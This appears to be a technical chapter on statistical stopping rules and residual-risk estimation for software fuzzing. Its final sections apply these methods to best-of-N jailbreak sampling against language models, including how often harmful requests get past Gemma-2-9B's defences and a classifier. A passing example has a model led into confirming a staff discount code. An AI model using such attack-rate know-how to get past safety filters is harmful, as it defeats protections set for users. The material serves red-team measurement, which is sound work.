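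Ordinary frequencies don't help us estimate the probability of groups we haven't seen yet. If a group appeared in 10 of 100 messages, we would estimate its probability as 10%. If we do this for every group seen so far, the estimates add up to 100%, which leaves 0% for the unseen groups.

The solution is to set aside one of the n tests and compare it with the rest. It shows something new if its species is a *singleton*, meaning a species that has appeared exactly once. If there are f₁ singletons, then a fraction f₁/n of the tests would have been discoveries if they had come last. The next test is in almost the same position as the one set aside, so

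$$\text{discovery probability}\approx\frac{f_1}{n}$$

The match isn't exact because the test set aside has only n − 1 others to compare with, while the next test will have n. If species i has probability pᵢ, then on average

$$\text{estimate}=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1},\qquad \text{true value}=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n}$$

The estimate is therefore too high on average, by at most 1/n. The Fuzzing Book checks the method by simulating 2,000 messages with 17,576 possible groups. The messages contained 1,009 different groups, of which 802 appeared once, so the estimate was 802/2,000, or 40.1%. In another 1,000 simulated messages, 41.2% used a group that hadn't appeared in the first 2,000.

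Suppose the retailer runs 10,000 random tests on the checkout program and treats each path through the code as a species. If 20 paths have appeared only once, the estimated chance that the next test takes a new path is 20/10,000, or 0.2%. The retailer can expect to run about 500 more tests to find a new path.

How accurate is this? Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, showed that the mean squared error is at worst about 0.62/n for large n. With 10,000 tests, that would mean a typical error of 0.8 percentage points, four times the estimate itself. But the worst case involves far more singletons than this. Their more specific formula also uses f₂, the number of species seen exactly twice:

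$$\text{mean squared error}\approx\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{2f_2}{n}+\frac{f_1}{n}\left(1-\frac{f_1}{n}\right)\right]$$

If 10 paths have appeared twice, the typical error is about 0.06 percentage points.

If none of the 10,000 tests failed, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate, which is tighter than the Good-Turing estimate of 0.2%. The Good-Turing estimate is higher because it covers every new path, and most new paths are harmless. But it shows how often the search is finding new paths, and it still works after the tester has found some failures.

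A crash can also happen on a path that earlier tests took safely. The Fuzzing Book handles this by splitting each path into two species, one with a crash and one without. As long as no test has crashed, the split doesn't change the number of singletons, so the same estimate covers crashes on familiar paths. But the argument is weak when there are very few singletons. If every path has appeared at least twice, the estimate is zero, yet 10,000 clean tests still can't rule out a crash rate of 0.03%. It would be sensible not to claim a bound below 3/n after n tests, whatever the estimate.

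### Applying a stopping threshold

To use the estimate as a stopping rule, the tester chooses a threshold before the campaign and stops when the estimate falls below it. Suppose the retailer chooses 0.01%, or one in 10,000. At 0.2%, it continues testing. With 15 singletons after 100,000 tests, the estimate is 0.015%, so it continues. With 16 singletons after 200,000 tests, the estimate is 0.008%, so it stops. Between the last two checks, some singletons turned up a second time and new ones appeared, for a net gain of one. The estimate still fell because the number of tests doubled.

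*Assurances in Software Testing* proposes that certification companies set such thresholds for different levels of acceptable risk. The resulting guarantee would apply to attackers whose resources and fuzzers are no better than the tester's.

Böhme tried the estimator on a campaign that used AFL, a popular fuzzer, to test libjpeg-turbo, an image library that many browsers use. The table shows the campaign at two points.

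| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Singleton paths | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated discovery probability | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

The last row, which AFL normally displays, is misleading. Discoveries were about ten times rarer after 24 hours than after 12, but this row makes the search look more productive at 24 hours. Böhme found that an estimate based on the latest gap could change by a factor of 10,000 within seconds. The Good-Turing estimate was much steadier because it uses the whole log.

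Böhme judged that the tester should probably stop after 24 hours. Continuing for the rest of the week added roughly 300 paths to the 5,100 or so already found, and produced no crashes.

The total number of species is harder to estimate. Böhme used a formula by the statistician Anne Chao, which adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number of species already found. It gave about 6,370 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24 hours. The second estimate was too low, since the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths by the end of the week. A rule such as "stop at 95% of all paths" depends on this less reliable number.

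Time limits are also a poor substitute for a threshold. In Böhme's main experiment, the estimated discovery probabilities for six programs differed by up to four orders of magnitude after 96 hours, so giving every program the same time would have left some much less explored than others.

### What the estimate assumes

The Good-Turing estimator assumes that tests are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The distribution can have any shape, so a fuzzer may generate typical inputs more often than others, as long as the probabilities stay the same throughout. The assumption fails if the fuzzer works through inputs in a set order or adjusts the probabilities in response to results. AFL does adjust them, so the libjpeg-turbo figures contain some adaptive bias.

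The estimate also applies only to inputs that the fuzzer can produce, in the proportions in which it produces them. Many file formats begin with a fixed identifier. If it is four bytes long, random bytes will match it about once in 4.3 billion tests. The program would reject nearly every file from a fuzzer that sends random bytes, and the estimate would soon be close to zero. That would be correct for random bytes, but the code that processes real files, which all start with the identifier, would remain untested.

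### When one test shows many new things

The discussion so far has assumed that each test belongs to one species. If the tester counts statements or other small pieces of code instead of whole paths, one test can reach thousands of them. Dividing the number of singletons by the number of tests then estimates the coverage rate, which may be far higher than the discovery probability.

*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) illustrates the problem with an imaginary program with two branches. Most tests take a branch with 20 to 30 code elements, while a few take the other, which has about 1,000.

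| Tests so far | Singletons | Tests containing a singleton | Good-Turing estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 1 | 23.0 | 1.0 |
| 99 | 4 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 1,021 | 3 | 10.21 | 0.03 |
| 189 | 1,019 | 2 | 5.39 | 0.01 |
| 190 | 1,533 | 3 | 8.07 | 0.02 |

The 100th test is the first to take the long branch. The number of singletons jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the Good-Turing estimate becomes 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. The elements on the long branch are dependent because a test can't reach the later ones without passing through the earlier ones. The estimator counts them as a thousand separate discoveries, although they came from a single test.

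Lee and Böhme's estimator counts the tests that contain at least one singleton:

$$\text{discovery probability}\approx\frac{\text{tests containing at least one singleton}}{n}$$

After the 100th test this gives 3/100, or 0.03. As before, a test that we set aside shows something new compared with the others if it contains at least one singleton, whether it contains one or a thousand. The estimate is never higher than 1 or than the Good-Turing estimate. It builds on earlier work by Ma and Chao, who developed their method with classical Chinese poems in mind, where certain characters tend to occur together in a line.

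A direct calculation would need a record of every element that every test reached, which is impractical for millions of tests. Lee and Böhme instead keep a list of groups, each containing the singletons from one test. Suppose a test reaches new elements A, B and C, which form one group. A later test reaches A again, along with a new element D. The groups are now {B, C} and {D}, so two tests contain singletons. If a third test reaches B and C, only {D} remains and the count falls to one. The fuzzer can discard each test's record once it has updated the groups.

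They also found that the fuzzer can ignore some code elements without changing the estimate, because another singleton always accompanies them. Ignoring these elements reduced the total by 43% on average and made the fuzzers faster on all eight test programs.

### Results on real programs

Lee and Böhme presented the work in April 2026 at ICSE, a software engineering conference. They tested both estimators on eight programs from FuzzBench, a standard benchmark for fuzzers. They switched off the feedback in the fuzzer AFL++ so that its tests would be independent draws from a fixed distribution, then ran it 20 times on each program, for 24 hours each time. To find the true discovery probability after n tests, they ran another n tests and counted how many reached something new.

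At the median, the new estimator's error was about a fifth of Good-Turing's. The improvement was largest on programs where one test often reached many new elements. One run on Freetype2, a font library, had 425 singletons after 24 hours, but only 59 tests contained them. When the fuzzer ran the same number of tests again, 58 of them reached something new. On Libpng, an image library, the new estimator's error was 95% of Good-Turing's. One Libpng run ended with six singletons in six different tests, so the two estimates were identical.

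The table shows how this affects stopping. The "correct" time is when the measured discovery probability first reached the threshold. All times are averages in minutes.

| Program | Threshold | Correct time | Good-Turing | New estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sqlite3 | 1 in 1,000 | 6.4 | 356 | 7.2 |
| Sqlite3 | 1 in 10,000 | 329 | Not reached in 24 hours | 348 |
| Freetype2 | 1 in 10,000 | 93 | 355 | 92 |
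| Libpng | 1 in 10 million | 292 | 565 | 539 |
| Libpcap | 1 in 100 million | 1.6 | 781 | 567 |

Both estimators failed badly on Libpcap, where random testing found very little. On the other seven programs, the new estimator missed the correct time by a median of 17%, compared with 127% for Good-Turing. The paper bases its claim of about seven times less wasted testing on this comparison.

Even the new estimate is far above the true risk of finding a bug. On four programs with bugs that random fuzzing could find within a day, it was roughly 40 to 350 times too high, while Good-Turing was about 125 to 3,600 times too high. The errors reported in the paper differ by factors of 3 to 20, less than the one to two orders of magnitude described in the abstract. Most of the new estimate's error comes from the fact that most new code contains no bug. A tester who relies on the estimate will usually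 test longer than necessary, which wastes computing time but is safer than stopping early.

Lee and Böhme also ran the fuzzer with its feedback switched on (greybox fuzzing). They adapted an existing method that makes a separate estimate for each stored input, then averages the estimates, weighting each by how often the fuzzer picks that input. Counting tests instead of singletons made this method more accurate on seven programs and had almost no effect on the eighth. On Sqlite3 it reduced the error by 97%. The adapted estimates were still too high by a geometric mean factor of about 33, compared with 71 for the original method. One reason is that newly stored inputs start with a high default estimate, which can dominate the average if the fuzzer keeps adding them.

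A simpler method counts only the singletons found since the fuzzer last stored a new input. Its estimates were instead too low, by a factor of about 2,600 on average and at least 100 on every program, so a tester who used it could stop far too early.

### Why each new bug costs more

When the discovery probability is low, the wait for the next discovery is long. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) studied how quickly that wait grows, using more than four processor-years of campaigns on almost 300 programs. Böhme and Falk found that doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find the same bugs again. But finding one more bug in the same time can require doubling the machines, and the bug after that can require doubling them again.

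The results for larger sets of machines come from dividing the times in existing campaign records by 2, 4, 8 and so on, not from running more machines. This assumes that extra machines lose no time to coordination, so the time to find known bugs halves with each doubling by construction. The result for new bugs is an empirical finding, because it depends on when discoveries happened in the recorded campaigns. For 263 of the programs, the number of extra discoveries rose almost exactly linearly with the number of doublings.

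In practice, the amount of computation needed is probably higher. In a small additional experiment, 32 greybox fuzzers that didn't share their discoveries did little better than 32 blackbox fuzzers.

The number of tests needed rises because bugs differ enormously in how easy they are to find. In an imaginary program with ten bugs, a random test triggers the easiest with probability 1 in 1,000, the next with probability 1 in 2,000, and so on, with the probability halving each time. The table shows how many bugs a tester can expect to find in n tests. This is the sum of 1 − (1 − p)^n over the ten bugs, where p is the probability that a single test triggers a given bug. The last column is for a program whose ten bugs all have a probability of 1 in 32,000.

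| Tests | Bugs found (unequal) | Bugs found (equal) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 2,000 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| 4,000 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 8,000 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| 16,000 | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| 32,000 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 64,000 | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| 128,000 | 8.1 | 9.8 |
| 256,000 | 8.9 | 10.0 |

When each bug is half as likely to turn up as the one before, each doubling of the number of tests finds about one more bug, until few are left. By the time the tester has run enough tests to find one bug, the easier ones have already turned up, and the next takes about twice as many tests. The last few bugs take far fewer tests to find when all bugs are equally likely. Böhme and Falk ran similar simulations with up to 1,000 species and got the same straight line, with tests on a log scale, when the probabilities were very unequal. They stress that the law depends on this inequality and fails if all bugs are equally likely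 or only one exists.

### Stopping when returns fall

Falling returns are therefore weak evidence that a program is running out of bugs. In the unequal example, the tester finds about 0.9 bugs between 1,000 and 2,000 tests, and another 0.9 between 64,000 and 128,000, which takes 64 times as many tests. A chart of bugs found against tests run would look almost flat at 64,000 tests, even though nearly three of the ten bugs remained.

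In the same example, the chance that the next test finds a new bug is only about 1 in 48,000 after 64,000 tests. That may be low enough to stop testing, but the retailer should consider expected use when it chooses its threshold. If 10,000 customers a day send inputs like the test inputs, one of them will trigger an undiscovered bug about every five days.

A rule such as "stop after a week with no new bugs" is unreliable for a related reason. If each doubling of the campaign's length finds about one bug, a campaign that has run for a month needs roughly another month to find the next. A week without new bugs is likely at that stage and is weak evidence of how many are left.

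Lower thresholds also require many more tests. In the Freetype2 run, the number of tests containing singletons stayed between 51 and 71 at every check from the first minute to the end of the day. The estimate fell almost entirely because the total number of tests grew, so a threshold ten times lower needed about ten times as many tests. On average, Freetype2 reached 1 in 1,000 after 10 minutes and 1 in 10,000 after 93 minutes. Sqlite3 needed about 50 times as long for the same step.

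The doubling pattern can help a tester decide whether the next bug is worth its cost. If a campaign has spent $1,000 on computing and has been finding one bug each time its spending doubles, the next bug will cost about another $1,000, and the one after that about $2,000. These averages can change suddenly. When Böhme and Falk extended their libxml2 campaigns to three months, coverage rose unexpectedly, and discoveries then settled into a second straight line.

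Attackers face the same diminishing returns. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google finds nothing more on 25,000 machines, then uses 100 times as many for a month, and finds and fixes five critical bugs. A hundredfold increase is about 6.6 doublings, so Google found about 0.75 bugs per doubling. An attacker with the same fuzzer and twice Google's new number of machines could expect to find about 0.75 more. They put the attacker's chance of finding a bug at about 15%, which seems to overlook that the hundredfold increase found five bugs.

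All of this assumes the search method stays the same. Security researchers commenting on the paper pointed out that a better fuzzer can make a bug far easier to find, sometimes by orders of magnitude. Once each new bug requires twice as many tests as the last, improving the fuzzer may be a better use of money than running the old one longer.

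## How feedback distorts the estimate of what remains

The estimators in the last section assume a fixed distribution of tests, but a feedback search changes that distribution as it runs. Researchers call the resulting error in the estimates *adaptive bias*.

### How one saved input changes the risk

Suppose the retailer runs a greybox fuzzer on its checkout program, which has one bug left. The program crashes when an order contains an expired voucher inside another voucher. Altering the starting inputs triggers the crash about once in a million tests. About once in 20,000 tests, it produces an order with a valid inner voucher, which doesn't cause a crash but reaches new code. The fuzzer saves that order and concentrates on altering it, and from then on triggers the crash once in a hundred tests.

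Suppose the fuzzer has not produced an inner voucher after 10,000 tests. A perfect estimate of the residual risk would then be one in a million. The chance of a crash in the next 100,000 tests is about 99%, because the fuzzer will almost certainly save an order with an inner voucher along the way. A tester relying on the estimate would put that chance at about 10%. The estimate is correct for the next test, but it is too low by a factor of 10,000 once the fuzzer has saved such an order.

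Estimates can stay too low after the save. Suppose the fuzzer saved the order at test 20,000 and has since run 50 tests without a crash, which has about a 60% chance of happening. Applied to the whole log, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.015% on the risk of a crash per test. The true risk is now 1%, or 67 times as high. The bound is too low because nearly all the clean tests in the log came from a distribution that the fuzzer no longer uses.

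The discount-code search works the same way. Once a message gets the model to confirm that a staff code exists, later messages build on that confirmation, so the hundreds of earlier refusals are poor evidence of what the later messages will achieve.

### How far the estimates fall short

In 2018, Böhme reported that the species estimators performed well even for AFL, which adapts as it runs. However, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing systematically and substantially understate the risk in greybox campaigns. If a tester stops when such an estimate reaches the threshold, the campaign might have to run orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk reaches it.

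How much longer the search must run depends on how quickly discoveries become rarer. Suppose the estimate of the discovery probability is ten times too low. The tester needs ten times as many tests if the true probability falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of tests, and a hundred times as many if it falls in proportion to 1/√n.

Böhme and colleagues also argue that nobody can estimate the residual risk of a greybox campaign directly. The voucher example suggests why. Before the first crash, the only direct evidence about crashes is the number of clean tests, and that number yields a risk estimate only if the crash probability stays constant. They recommend estimating the discovery probability instead and using it as an upper bound on the residual risk. The log contains plenty of evidence about discoveries, even when it contains no crashes.

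That bound applies only to the next test. Just before the fuzzer saves the inner voucher, the chance of reaching that new code is one in 20,000, which is above the crash risk of one in a million. Once it saves the voucher, the crash risk rises to 1%, far above one in 20,000. A correct estimate of the discovery probability can therefore be out of date after one test.

The study introduced two classes of corrected estimator. *Reset* estimators restart their counts as the search changes, so they use only tests from roughly the current distribution. *Mean local* estimators keep separate counts for each saved input and average the results. Liyanage (2021), in *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing*, reports that the mean local estimators did best in experiments with LibFuzzer, a widely used greybox fuzzer. The mean local version of Good-Turing had the lowest variance and almost never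 understated the discovery probability. This fits later measurements by Lee and Böhme, in which estimates averaged over saved inputs were too high and estimates based only on recent singletons were far too low.

Liyanage also describes a proof that, under what the thesis calls realistic assumptions, adaptive bias shrinks as the campaign gets longer. That is plausible, because one more saved input makes little difference to a fuzzer that already has thousands. However, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, note that the bias might level off or even grow again during a campaign. This could happen, for example, when a fuzzer finally gets past a format check after a month.

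### Why Good-Turing can be both too high and too low

Two errors push the Good-Turing estimate in opposite directions, which is why these findings seem to contradict the last section, where it overstated the risk. Dependencies between code elements push the estimate up, because one test can produce hundreds of singletons. Adaptation pushes it down, because most of the log comes from earlier, less effective versions of the search. Lee and Böhme switched the feedback off in their main experiments, so only the error from dependencies remained.

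Both effects are present in a greybox campaign, and their sizes vary. In the Freetype2 run described earlier, dependencies raised the estimate by a factor of about seven. If adaptation had lowered it by the same factor, the estimate would have been right by accident, but if adaptation had lowered it by a factor of 700, the estimate would have been about 100 times too low.

A tester can't tell from the log alone which error is larger. The dependency-aware estimator removes most of the upward error, so using it on a greybox log without also correcting for adaptation could make the estimate worse. A tester who would rather overestimate than underestimate what remains probably does better with the mean local method, which erred upwards in both sets of experiments. The tester can measure the error only by comparing the estimate with what further testing finds.

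### Predicting the coverage rate

A tester might instead ask how productive the search will be next week. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, predict the coverage rate, meaning the number of new code blocks that the fuzzer will reach in each 15-minute interval. Their method has four steps:

1. Record which blocks the fuzzer reached at least once in each interval.
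2. Take a short stretch of the campaign and shuffle the order of its intervals. The fuzzer changes little within a short stretch, and shuffling spreads any change evenly, so the result resembles a blackbox campaign.
3. Estimate the coverage rate for the shuffled stretch with a formula close to Good-Turing, counting intervals instead of tests.
4. Repeat this for stretches throughout the campaign, plot the estimates against time with both axes on log scales, fit a straight line and extend it.

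Suppose the fitted rate is 8 new blocks per interval after 50 hours and 4 after 100 hours. The line predicts 2 after 200 hours and 1 after 400. If the retailer has decided to stop at one new block per interval, it can compare the cost of another 300 hours with the value of what the fuzzer is likely to find.

The researchers tested the method on five programs, running 30 week-long AFL++ campaigns on each. They compared it with Chao and Jost's standard method from ecology, which doesn't account for feedback. The average log error ranged from 0.07 to 0.9 for the new method and from 0.2 to 2.9 for the older one. If these are base-ten logarithms, as the paper's references to orders of magnitude imply, the new method was off by a factor of 1.2 to 8 on average, and the older one by a factor of 1.6 to about 800.

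For deciding when to stop, it matters more whether the search has slowed to the target rate at the predicted time. The table shows the median ratio of the actual rate to the target rate, which would be 1 if the predictions were perfect.

| Program | Target (new blocks per interval) | Chao and Jost | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freetype2 | 0.52 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Gif2png | 0.02 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| JsonCpp | 0.02 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
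| JasPer | 0.12 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Readelf | 0.22 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The improvement was statistically significant only for the first three programs. On every program, both methods would have stopped the campaign too early, while the fuzzer was still finding new code at 1.4 to 2.5 times the target rate. An error of that size is tolerable for planning a budget, but a tester who needs a guarantee would have to add a safety margin.

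Short stretches gave the best predictions on four of the five programs, as expected if drift in the fuzzer's behaviour is the main source of error. But the method needs a fairly long record. On Freetype2, it did slightly worse than the older method when the campaign had run for less than about 50 hours. It also assumes that the straight line will continue, which may not happen, since Böhme and Falk saw coverage jump in their three-month libxml2 campaigns.

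### Estimating the maximum reachable coverage

If testers knew how much code a fuzzer could ever reach, they could stop at 95% or 99% of it. In principle, a long enough campaign would reveal this maximum. In *Reachable Coverage*, Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) looked for it by running week-long campaigns with 11 fuzzers on 32 programs, which took more than a century of processor time. Coverage levelled off on only one program. On most of the others, each tenfold increase in campaign length added about the same amount of coverage.

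Analysing the program without running it doesn't give a reliable maximum either. When the researchers checked one such tool on 138 open-source projects, fuzzing had already covered more functions than the tool considered reachable in over half of them. The tool probably also listed functions that can't be reached. In the typical project, fuzzing had not covered about 30% of the functions it listed as reachable, although months of continuous fuzzing had stopped adding coverage in most projects.

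They then tried seven statistical estimators, including some related to the Chao formula from the last section. Where the true maximum was known, the estimators improved as campaigns got longer, and the *jackknife* estimators had the smallest errors. The simplest jackknife adds roughly one unseen element for every singleton. Where the maximum was unknown, all seven predicted false peaks, meaning that the fuzzer reached the predicted maximum and kept finding new code.

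The total is harder to estimate than the discovery probability because very different totals can give the same probability. Suppose the next test has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a new branch. There might be one unseen branch with that chance, or a thousand unseen branches with a chance of one in a billion each. The logs would look much the same after a million tests in either case, so Chao offered the formula as a lower bound on the total. A tester who treats this lower bound as a best guess will tend to stop too soon.

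Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter test of these estimators in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*. The test uses large artificial programs whose reachable code is known. The researchers convert randomly generated grammars into programs that read text in those grammars, and add some unreachable code so that an estimator can't succeed by always answering 100%. Each of twelve estimators passes if the true maximum lies within its 90% confidence interval.

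The plan also includes a check for real programs, where nobody knows the true maximum. The researchers would divide the same campaign into 15-minute intervals and then into, say, 60-minute ones. The interval length is arbitrary, so a reliable estimator should give about the same answer both times. Any tester can run this check on an existing log, though an estimator could pass it and still be consistently wrong.

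Attanayake and colleagues plan to test a stopping rule based on Liyanage's 2023 doctoral thesis, which suggested that adaptive bias is negligible once the number of singletons (elements seen exactly once) equals the number of elements seen exactly twice. From then on, the number of singletons would be an upper limit on the number of elements still unseen. A tester could then estimate the maximum number of elements and continue until the fuzzer reached it.

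The limit holds when all elements are equally likely. Take a program with 1,000 elements, each of which a test reaches with probability 1 in 1,000. After 2,000 tests, about 271 elements have appeared exactly once (singletons) and 135 have not appeared. The number of singletons is twice the number of unseen elements, so it is a safe upper limit.

If another 1,000 elements sit behind a check that few inputs pass, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in a given test, singletons and doubles still become equal after about 2,000 tests, at roughly 270 each. About 1,130 elements are then unseen, four times the supposed limit. Attanayake and colleagues acknowledge that such programs can be constructed but hypothesize that they are rare in practice. Such checks are common in file formats, however, and getting past them is one of the main reasons for using feedback.

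To test the rule, the researchers plan to run AFL++ with and without feedback from the same starting inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the two estimates of the maximum should agree when there are as many singletons as doubles. They would also check the estimates against ten generated programs whose maximums are known. Both the 2025 and 2026 papers are registered reports, which describe a study before it begins, so neither contains results. Until results support the rule, having as many singletons as doubles is weak grounds for ending a campaign.

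### Saturation rules and extreme values

Many testers skip estimation and stop when some count, such as crashes or coverage, hasn't risen for a set time. The choice of count matters because the first crash may take hours to appear, while coverage can keep growing in code that has little to do with security.

In *Green Fuzzing*, Lipp, Elsner and colleagues (2023) track coverage of only the functions that a separate method predicts are likely to contain vulnerabilities, and end the campaign when that coverage stops growing. In 24-hour campaigns, this happened 6 to 12 hours before crashes and ordinary function coverage levelled off. Stopping then missed, on average, fewer than 0.5 of 12.5 bugs (less than 4%). *Function Clustering-Based Fuzzing Termination* (2025) reports saving 1.4 to 7.2 hours (5% to 30%) on eight libraries while missing an average of 0.25 bugs.

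These are good trade-offs for a company that fuzzes hundreds of programs and can use the saved hours on other programs. The averages are less useful to a tester with one critical program, because the rules don't estimate its remaining risk. The rules also depend on predicting where the bugs are. A red-teamer could copy the idea by watching only for new types of severe failure, but would stop too early if the severe failures were in a category nobody had marked as important.

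A different approach suits failures that vary in size. *Differential fuzzing* runs a program on related inputs and looks for differences in its behaviour. For example, if a password check takes longer when the first letter is right, an attacker can guess the password one letter at a time. The tester wants to know whether there is a much larger difference than the largest found so far.

*Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) applies the statistics of rare extremes to Java libraries that leak information in this way. Engineers use the same theory to estimate how high a river might flood. In a common version of the method, the analyst divides the record into blocks and fits a curve to the largest value from each. The curve gives the chance that the largest value in a future block will exceed a given size. The paper compares extreme value theory with simpler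 bounds such as Markov's inequality. If the average difference is 1 millisecond, Markov's inequality implies that at most 2% of tests can show a difference of 50 milliseconds or more. This bound holds for any distribution with no negative values, but it is usually far too high.

A fitted curve can give a tighter estimate because it uses the shape of the data, but it is reliable only if that shape stays the same. If the fuzzer saves an input that exposes a different kind of leak, the earlier maxima may not predict the new ones. The method would also be hard to apply to a grader that scores answers from 1 to 10, since most of the maxima would fall on a few values and none could exceed 10.

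### Looking too often

Even with no adaptive bias, a tester can stop too early by checking a noisy estimate again and again. Suppose the threshold is a discovery probability of 1%, and the true value stays at 2%. After every 100 tests, the tester calculates the share of those 100 that showed something new, and stops if it is below 1%. That happens only if none of the 100 tests showed anything new, which has a probability of 0.98^100, or about 13%. With k separate blocks of 100 tests, the chance that at least one meets the rule is

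$$1-(1-0.98^{100})^k$$

| Number of checks | Chance of having stopped wrongly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 5 | 51% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 20 | 94% |

Each check is fairly reliable by itself, but the rule is applied many times, and a single estimate that falls below the threshold by chance ends the campaign for good. Using the whole log instead of the latest 100 tests greatly reduces this risk. In the same example, the chance of a wrong stop then rises only from 13% at the first check to 19% by the fourth, and grows slowly after that. Wrong stops are more likely when the true value is just above the threshold, because a small dip in the estimate is then enough to cause one.

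A common version of this mistake is to continue until the last 300 tests are all clean, then apply the rule of three and report a failure rate of at most 1%. If the target really fails on 1% of tests, a tester who runs exactly 300 has about a 5% chance of seeing no failures, but one who keeps going is certain to reach 300 clean tests in a row eventually, after about 1,900 tests on average. Resetting the count after each failure is reasonable if the developer has fixed the cause, but not if the target is unchanged.

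The simplest remedy is to fix the number of tests in advance and check the results only once, at the end. This wastes effort if the answer is clear early, and it offers no valid way to continue testing if the result is borderline.

### Limits that hold whenever the tester stops

A *confidence sequence* lets the tester check the results after every test. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value if the sample size was chosen in advance. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each test, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The tester can therefore stop at any point, for any reason, and use the latest interval.

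One way to construct such a sequence is to imagine a gambler who thinks the failure rate is not p. The gambler starts with $1 and bets on the result of each test, at odds that would be fair if the rate were p. If the rate is p and the gambler can't borrow, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20 by Ville's inequality, however long the game lasts. If the gambler reaches $20, the tester rules out p. The interval consists of all the rates the tester hasn't ruled out.

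If the gambler spreads the first dollar evenly over all possible failure rates, the winnings after n clean tests are

$$\frac{1}{(n+1)(1-p)^n}$$

Setting this equal to 20 and solving for small p gives an upper limit of

$$p_{\text{upper}}\approx\frac{3+\ln(n+1)}{n}$$

This is the rule of three with an extra term, which is the price of being able to look at any time.

| Clean tests | Rule of three | Confidence sequence |
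|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.99% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.12% |

To claim a failure rate below 1%, the tester now needs about 980 clean tests instead of 299, but can continue after a failure. The limit will still fall below 1% if later results are good enough. If the true rate is 1% or more, the chance that the limit ever falls below 1% is at most 5%. Other ways of spreading the bets give tighter limits when the tester expects failures to be rare. A tester who will make no claim after a single failure can still use the ordinary rule of three.

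Confidence sequences remove the error caused by checking the results repeatedly, but they don't correct a faulty grader or make the test inputs resemble real use. The version above also assumes that the failure rate stays at p. Some versions let the failure rate vary and give an interval for the average chance of failure over the tests so far.

For blackbox testing, such an average also gives a safe upper limit on the current discovery probability, because each discovery leaves less to find and the probability can only fall. In a greybox campaign, one saved input can raise the probability. In the voucher example, the confidence sequence gives an upper limit of about 0.06% after 20,000 clean tests. That limit is correct for those tests, but the risk jumps to 1% as soon as the fuzzer saves the order with the inner voucher. To get a limit that applies to the current search, the tester has to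 stop the search from adapting and measure it in a separate phase.

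## Repeated sampling of the same model

Best-of-N sampling repeats a request, either unchanged or with random variations. It has no adaptive bias because the grader's output is used only to decide when to stop. If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, the chance of meeting that goal within N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. However, p varies between goals, and the tester doesn't know by how much.

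### Why one average rate can't be extrapolated

Suppose a tester has 100 goals in four equal groups. A single attempt succeeds 10% of the time on goals in the easiest group, and 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of the time in the three progressively harder groups, for an average of 2.8%. The table compares the true ASR@N with the value the formula gives for that average.

| Attempts per goal | True ASR@N | Calculated from the average rate |
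|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 19% | 25% |
| 100 | 43% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 68% | Almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 91% | Almost 100% |

Most successful attempts come from the easiest group. Once the tester has met those goals, further successes on them don't raise ASR@N, but the formula treats them as if they were spread over all 100 goals.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests to Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, under two defences. The success rate per attempt was 0.23% when the model was told to assess each request before answering it, and 4.44% when a separate classifier blocked suspicious requests. If all requests were equally hard, these rates would give an ASR@100 of 21% and 99%, but the measured figures were 12% and 10%.

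The classifier's failures were concentrated on very few goals because the attack used one fixed prompt per goal, and the classifier nearly always gave the same prompt the same verdict. In a run with a different target, it let through all 100 attempts on 10 goals, none on 86, and some on the other four. Repeating a prompt 100 times therefore tests the model's answer 100 times but tests the classifier little more than sending it once would.

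Repeated attempts can also be identical without anyone noticing. In an early version of their experiments, Zhang and colleagues used a fixed prompt and turned off the randomness in the target's answers, so their 100 attempts were one attempt repeated. Each response looked normal on its own. They now divide the number of distinct responses to each goal by the number of attempts and take the median across goals. After the fix, this median was between 0.97 and 1.00 in their main tests. A low value can indicate a fault but doesn't prove one, because a filter that returns the same refusal every time also produces a low value.

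If the attempts are genuinely different, a tester can calculate the early part of the curve exactly from stored results. For a goal with k successes in M attempts, the chance that a random selection of N of them includes a success is

$$1-\binom{M-k}{N}\Big/\binom{M}{N}$$

Averaging this over goals gives ASR@N. With two successes in 100 attempts at a goal, for example, the chance of meeting it within ten attempts is 19%. The formula works only up to N = M, so a forecast for a larger budget needs an assumption about the goals still unmet.

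### The power law

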